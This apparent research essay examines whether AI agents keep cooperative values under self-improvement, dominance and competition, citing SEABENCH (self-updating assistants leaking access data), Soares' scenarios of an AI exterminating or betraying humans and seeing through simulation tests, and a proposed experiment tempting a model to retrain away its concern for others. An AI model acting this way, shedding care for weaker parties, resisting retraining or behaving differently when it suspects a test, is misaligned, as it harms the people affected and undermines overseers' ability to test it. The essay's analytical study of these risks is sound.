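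A habit of fairness could disappear in the same way as tool use, though tool use isn't a cooperative value. An agent that dealt for a month with partners who could do nothing for it might pick up the habit of ignoring partners. It might then ignore one whose help it needed, or one it would have wanted to help if it had stopped to think.

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether self-improvement itself causes such failures by comparing personal assistants that could update themselves with otherwise identical assistants that could not. With each of the three language models tested, the researchers found cases where the updated assistant failed a safety test that its twin passed. In one example, an assistant changed its instructions after feedback on one task and then gave away unnecessary access information in a later one. Das and colleagues searched for such cases,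 so their results show that the failures can happen but not how common they are.

Goal-content integrity gives little protection against this kind of drift, because an assistant that saves a tip about working faster may never compare its future with and without a value. To protect its values, it would have to check how each new note affects the way it treats people, even when the note seems unrelated.

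### Offering a model a real gain

None of these experiments tested an agent that was strong, could alter its own weights and stood to gain by dropping a cooperative value. Stroganov's models could edit only their prompts, and Hao and Ho's models only answered questions. Shao and colleagues did test some models whose weights changed through training on tasks the models had generated, and those models became less safe. But the training procedure changed the weights, and the models didn't choose which values to keep.

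Researchers could come closer to testing this by giving a model control over part of its own training in a sealed computer system. Suppose the model has a project to complete and regularly gives some of its computing time to a weaker program that can do nothing in return. The researchers offer it extra computing time if it will train itself to stop caring about the weaker program. The agent with 100 units and a *w* of 2 would accept only an offer of more than 10 units. By varying the offer, the researchers could estimate how much the model cares about the weaker program, and not just whether it says it cares.

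The researchers would also need to ask the model what it expected to do after the change. A model that accepted a tiny offer might not care about its partner, or it might wrongly expect to go on sharing, like the ignorant agent that Everitt and colleagues described. The researchers could tell these cases apart by showing the model a copy of itself that had stopped sharing after the training, and then repeating the offer.

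A refusal would be harder to interpret, because the model might suspect a test and refuse to avoid being retrained or switched off. To remove that motive, researchers would have to convince it that nobody could punish it, and making that true would be dangerous.

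## Whether power frees an agent from partners and rivals

An agent strong enough to take what it used to trade for may still benefit from cooperating, though people who worry about such an agent usually assume it won't. Weaker parties may have something to trade, and an agent that is dominant on Earth can't be sure that nobody stronger exists elsewhere. If it has rivals, they give it reasons to behave well, but they may also outgrow it if it spends its resources on others.

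### Buying from the weak

An agent can gain by trading with someone who is worse than it is at everything, which economists call comparative advantage. Suppose that in one day a strong agent can make 100 tools or catch 100 baskets of fish, while its partner can make one tool or catch four baskets. The agent could catch two baskets in the time it takes to make two tools. If it makes the tools instead and swaps them for the partner's four baskets, it is two baskets better off, and the partner has two tools instead of the one it could have made.

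The example shows only that trading is better than ignoring the partner. A dominant agent could also take the shore where the partner fishes. If it could catch 20 extra baskets a day there, it would gain 18 more than by trading, before counting the effort of seizing and holding the shore. It would prefer to trade only if that effort were worth more than 18 baskets a day. As the agent's methods improve, it can probably get more out of the shore and seize it with less effort.

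Laws can change this calculation. If an agent is allowed to own property and make contracts, and would lose these rights for theft, it may get more of what it wants by buying than by stealing. But somebody has to be strong enough to enforce those laws against the agent, so this gives a reason to cooperate only to an agent that isn't yet dominant.

Even if the weak have something nobody else can supply, the agent may be able to sell it without keeping them alive. Soares imagines an AI that kills everyone but first scans their brains, in case it later meets aliens who would buy the scans.

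### A stronger agent somewhere else

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that beings more powerful than anything on Earth probably exist. He uses "cosmic host" for whatever beings have the most influence over the cosmos. They could be advanced civilizations in a very large universe, the creators of a simulation we live in, or gods. He thinks that if the host has norms, we have reason to respect those norms and to build AI that will respect them too. The host might reach our region later, or it might already decide how to act elsewhere by predicting what we do here.

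A selfish agent could take this seriously. Suppose the agent with 100 units cares only about its own resources, and thinks there is a probability *s* that a stronger being will take everything from it unless it leaves 10 units to its weaker partner. It expects to end up with 90 units if it shares and 100(1 − *s*) if it keeps everything, so it shares if *s* is above one in ten. If a gift of 0.01 units would satisfy the stronger being, a probability of just over one in 10,000 would be enough to make the agent share.

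But the agent must also consider beings that want something else. If there is a probability *t* that a stronger being would take everything because the agent shared, sharing is worth only 90(1 − *t*). When *s* and *t* are equal, the agent keeps everything. Soares raises this objection to the hope that simulators would reward an AI for sparing people. They might equally reward it for pursuing its own goals well, or for filling the universe with corkscrews.

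Bostrom gives some reasons to think the possibilities aren't evenly balanced. A host with many members would probably prefer a newcomer that cooperates and is easily satisfied, whatever its other goals. This is a fair reply, but it mainly concerns how the newcomer treats the host. Bostrom also warns that focusing only on the welfare of humans and other creatures on Earth may be objectionable, so the host's norms might not protect the agent's old partners. *What can we say about the cosmic host* questions the whole framework for relying on poorly supported assumptions about what advanced AIs and aliens would want and whether they would come to think alike.

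An agent could also keep its bargains with strong parties while betraying weak ones. Soares describes an AI whose mind contains extra parts that people can't understand but a cleverer alien can. The alien sees that the AI keeps its bargains with anyone able to read those parts, so it is willing to deal with the AI. The AI can still betray the people who released it, because they never understood what it would do.

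Soares compares such people to a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. The rock will do the same thing however the agent treats it, so the agent normally gains nothing by cooperating. He allows an exception if most of the powerful agents it expects to meet would refuse to deal with anyone who exploits rocks. He doubts that enough agents would refuse, or that trade with them would be worth more to the AI than the half of the reachable universe it might leave to us.

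### Doubt about whether the situation is real

A powerful agent might behave well because it suspects that its power is an illusion. Its makers could be testing it in a simulated world and planning to switch it off if it robs anyone.

Soares expects a superintelligent AI to see through such a test. The real world contains far more computing power than any simulation the AI's makers could run. The AI could look for signs of that power, for example by solving problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Solving them would be good evidence against a simulation run by people, but much weaker evidence against one run by beings with vastly more computing power than we have.

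People might also promise to create the doubt later. If the AI spared them, they would run many simulations of its situation and reward each copy that behaved well. An AI facing the choice would then think it was probably one of the copies. Soares calculates that an AI that wants to use as much of the universe as possible would score 1 if it took everything, but 0.51 if it handed over half and people spent one percent of the universe on its reward. The promise therefore doesn't persuade it, even if it is sure people would keep their word.

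A request for much less, such as a single star system, is harder to dismiss. A star system is about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach, so even a tiny chance of a large reward could make it worth giving up. Soares thinks the AI could become confident enough that no reward was coming. It would have to be about as sure of this as that a fair coin won't land heads 80 times in a row. It would also have to rule out mistakes in its own reasoning, which seems harder than he allows. But the AI could use the same star system to pursue other unlikely rewards, so people might not get it even though they are asking for so little.

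### Behaving well without caring

An agent that cared about nobody could act on any of these reasons. Even if *w*, the weight it gives to its partner's units, were 0, it could still buy fish, fear a stronger power and suspect that it was being tested. Trade, fear and doubt therefore give an agent reasons to behave cooperatively, but not to hold cooperative values.

Bostrom makes a similar distinction between prudential and moral reasons for respecting cosmic norms. He expects superintelligences to follow the norms as far as is prudent, but to follow them for moral reasons only if they have moral motives. In one of his examples, everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment has asked to keep the window open. A passenger strong enough to close it anyway may still have a moral reason to respect their wishes.

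He adds that some prudential reasons depend on ignorance. People who don't yet know what position they will hold have a selfish reason to want fair rules, but anyone who learns that they will be the strongest loses that reason. Similarly, an agent that treats its partners well only because it might meet someone stronger will stop if it becomes sure it never will.

Prudence can still help a real cooperative value survive. If an agent has to leave its partner 10 units anyway to avoid trouble, it gains nothing by deleting its concern for the partner. A selfish rival with the same worries would also leave 10 units, so it would have no advantage. The caring agent can fall behind only when it gives more than a selfish agent would.

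### How fast a rival could outgrow the agent

Suppose two lineages of agents start out the same size. One spends part of its resources on weaker partners and therefore grows 1 percent less than the other in every period, so the ratio between them is multiplied by 0.99 each time. After *n* periods, its share of the total is

0.99ⁿ / (1 + 0.99ⁿ)

| Periods | Share held by the lineage that gives |
|---|---|
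| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 27% |
| 200 | 12% |
| 300 | 5% |
| 460 | 1% |

Like the honest shopkeeper who goes bankrupt, every member of the slower lineage might endorse its values to the end.

If the same lineage gives away 10 percent of its resources once and then grows as fast as its rival, its share falls to 0.9/1.9, or about 47 percent, and stays there. A strong agent might make such a one-off sacrifice by leaving its partners the land they live on. If it instead gave them a tenth of its resources every period, its share would fall to 1 percent after about 44 periods.

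A lineage can grow even as its share shrinks. If the faster lineage grows by 3 percent a period, the slower one will be almost 8,000 times its original size by the time its share reaches 1 percent. Its partners could be very well off, but they would be in danger if the faster lineage wanted their resources and had become strong enough to take them.

An agent can reason carefully and still be outgrown by others. An updateless agent, like the hitchhiker who pays the driver after she has rescued him, may follow the best policy by its own standard. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* explains that this doesn't mean selection favours agents with such decision theories or that they acquire more resources.

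### Large families and small ones

Human fertility is a partial test of how strongly growth rates shape what people value. If people who want many children tend to have children who also want many, large families should eventually become the norm, even if most people now prefer small ones.

Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, added this effect to the United Nations' population model. They started from the fact that large families produce more of the next generation. If one couple has one child and another has three, the average couple has two children, but the average child belongs to a family with 2.5. If children partly inherit their parents' tendency to have large or small families, average fertility will rise. Leaving out random variation, the change in each generation is

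change = h² × (θ − f)

Here *f* is the average number of children per woman, and *θ* is the average number of children in a child's family. The heritability *h²* is the proportion of the variation in fertility that comes from genes. Collins and Page set it at 0.3, in the middle of the usual estimates of 0.2 to 0.4. They also assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, for which *θ* equals *f* + 1. So once a country's fertility has completed its historical decline, fertility in the model rises by about 0.3 children per woman in each generation.

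This change raised the median projection of world fertility for the end of the century from 1.82 to 2.21 births per woman, and the projected population in 2100 from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion. It raised Europe's projected fertility from 1.83 to 2.46.

Collins and Page cite evidence that large families contribute disproportionately to the next generation. In a study of Danes born in 1968 and 1969, the 8.8 percent with at least four siblings accounted for 15.1 percent of the births to that group by the end of 1994. But the projection also assumes that no new way of life or other shock will reduce fertility again. Collins and Page admit that such changes are plausible and could delay the recovery.

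World fertility averaged 2.2 in 2024, well below the 2.52 for 2010 to 2015 that Collins and Page used as their starting point. They assumed that the decline would soon stop near replacement level. *How Long Will Population Fall?* contrasts this assumption with research suggesting that, without heritability, fertility could fall far below that level.

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Research Note*, object that inheritance doesn't guarantee growth even if it is strong. A high-fertility group can maintain itself without recruits only if

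share of children who keep the trait × daughters per woman ≥ 1

In their example, women in the high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters each, and 80 percent of those daughters keep the trait. That leaves 0.96 high-fertility daughters per woman, too few for the group to replace itself. Women in the low-fertility group have 0.33 daughters each, and a quarter of those daughters switch to high fertility. About three quarters of the population ends up in the high-fertility group, but the whole population still shrinks by a little over 1 percent per generation.

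They also found that high-fertility groups themselves are having fewer children. Fertility was falling in 46 of 48 mostly developing countries, and in all 16 groups when they divided up Indian women. In the United States, religious women have more children than other women, but in both groups, women born in the 1970s had about 20 percent fewer children on average than those born in the 1940s.

The fertility record is therefore good evidence that selection is operating but weak evidence that it will soon prevail. Parents who have large families can't stop their children from adopting other people's ways. A ruthless lineage of agents could have the same problem. If it grew 1 percent faster than an equally large cooperative rival, but 1 percent of its members adopted the rival's values each period, it would fall from half of the total to about a third after 100 periods. Software can copy itself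 far more exactly than parents can pass on their preferences, so a difference in growth between two software lineages might last much longer.

### Growing first and giving later

Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano have both argued that unselfish values need not make an agent fall behind. A patient, unselfish agent can compete as hard as a selfish one while there are resources to win, then use what it has won for what it cares about.

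Suppose an agent's resources grow by 5 percent in each period. If it invests 10 units instead of giving them to its partner, it will have about 115 units to give after 50 periods. It gains by waiting only if it values the later gift highly enough. If it weights each period 0.99 times as much as the one before, a gift postponed by one period is worth 1.05 × 0.99 = 1.04 times as much to it, so it waits. If it weights each period only 0.9 times as much, the postponed gift is worth 0.945 times as much, so it gives now. The patient agent faces the same choice in the next period, so it keeps waiting until its growth slows.

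This is a strong reply for an agent that wants many happy people to exist eventually, because that agent cares little about who they are or when they live. But a partner who needs food this winter gains nothing from a fortune in 50 periods. While the agent competes, it may treat its partners exactly as a ruthless agent would, and even take their land if this helps it grow. An agent that cares about those particular partners would have to make an exception for them. If it could keep them alive with a single gift at the start, it would lose little ground, but if they needed help in every period, it would fall behind.

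The agent must also keep its values while it waits. A selfish agent that wants its successors to be powerful, whatever they value, can try risky new designs without checking them closely. An agent that wants its successors to care about its partners has to check each one. If the checks slow its growth by 1 percent a period, its share falls to 1 percent in the same 460 periods, even though it hasn't given anything away yet. If it skips the checks, it may no longer want to help by the time it can do so without falling behind. Reliable checks that barely slowed growth would therefore make this reply much stronger.

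### When nobody is left to compete

This kind of selection requires rivals. An agent that controls all the resources can give away a tenth of them in every period without anyone overtaking it.

Whether it could do so for a very long time is part of the debate about lock-in, the idea that advanced AI could make a society stable for billions of years. *Weak point in “most important century”* lists lock-in among the weakest points of its own essay series. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) defended the idea in more detail, arguing that artificial general intelligence could make it technically possible to preserve a complex set of values and act on them for millions of years or more. A digital agent could store many exact copies of its values and correct any copy that differed from the rest, but it would still have to interpret those values correctly as its understanding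 of the world changed.

A single agent may also face competition from its own copies. If it sends copies to distant stars, one that neglects its partners and uses all its resources to make more copies could spread faster than the others. The original would need to notice this and stop it, which would be hard if the copies travelled at nearly the speed of light. The agent could reduce the danger by sending fewer copies or giving them less freedom.

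Several agents could get the same protection from an agreement. If two lineages each spend 1 percent of their resources on weaker partners in every period, neither outgrows the other. Each would gain by secretly stopping, so they would need ways to inspect each other and punish cheating. Intelligence alone doesn't ensure they will reach such an agreement. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that a strategy can be the best choice given what an agent knew, even if it leads to a conflict that everyone would have done better to avoid. For example, each side might hold out for a larger share because it doesn't know how much the other will concede.

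Bostrom suggests that parties in conflict may both want an arbitrator strong enough to stop them fighting. The lineages might hand enforcement to such an arbitrator, but they would then depend on it keeping its values.

### The length of the race

The arithmetic for two lineages of equal size can be put in a form that covers all these cases. If the one that gives grows more slowly by a small fraction *d* in each period, and the competition lasts *T* periods, its final share is approximately

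1 / (1 + e^(*d* × *T*))

Here *e* is about 2.718. The share the lineage keeps depends on the product of *d* and *T*. The share is about 48 percent when the product is 0.1, 27 percent when it is 1, and 1 percent when it is 4.6.

An agent can reduce *d* by helping its partners with a single transfer, postponing its gifts, or finding ways to check its successors that use fewer resources. *d* is also lower if selfish rivals have to treat weaker parties well out of self-interest. The competition is shorter if one agent wins, if the rivals make an enforceable agreement, or if they divide up all the available resources and can then defend their shares. If *d* is 1 percent and the competition ends after 50 periods, the generous lineage is left with about 38 percent.

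A cooperative value is therefore most likely to disappear if many rivals compete for a very long time, the value slows growth in every period, and faster-growing lineages pass on their own values reliably. An early end to the competition preserves whatever values the survivors have by then. That would protect weaker partners if the winner still cared about them, but if the winner had dropped that concern to win, no kinder rival would be left to replace it.
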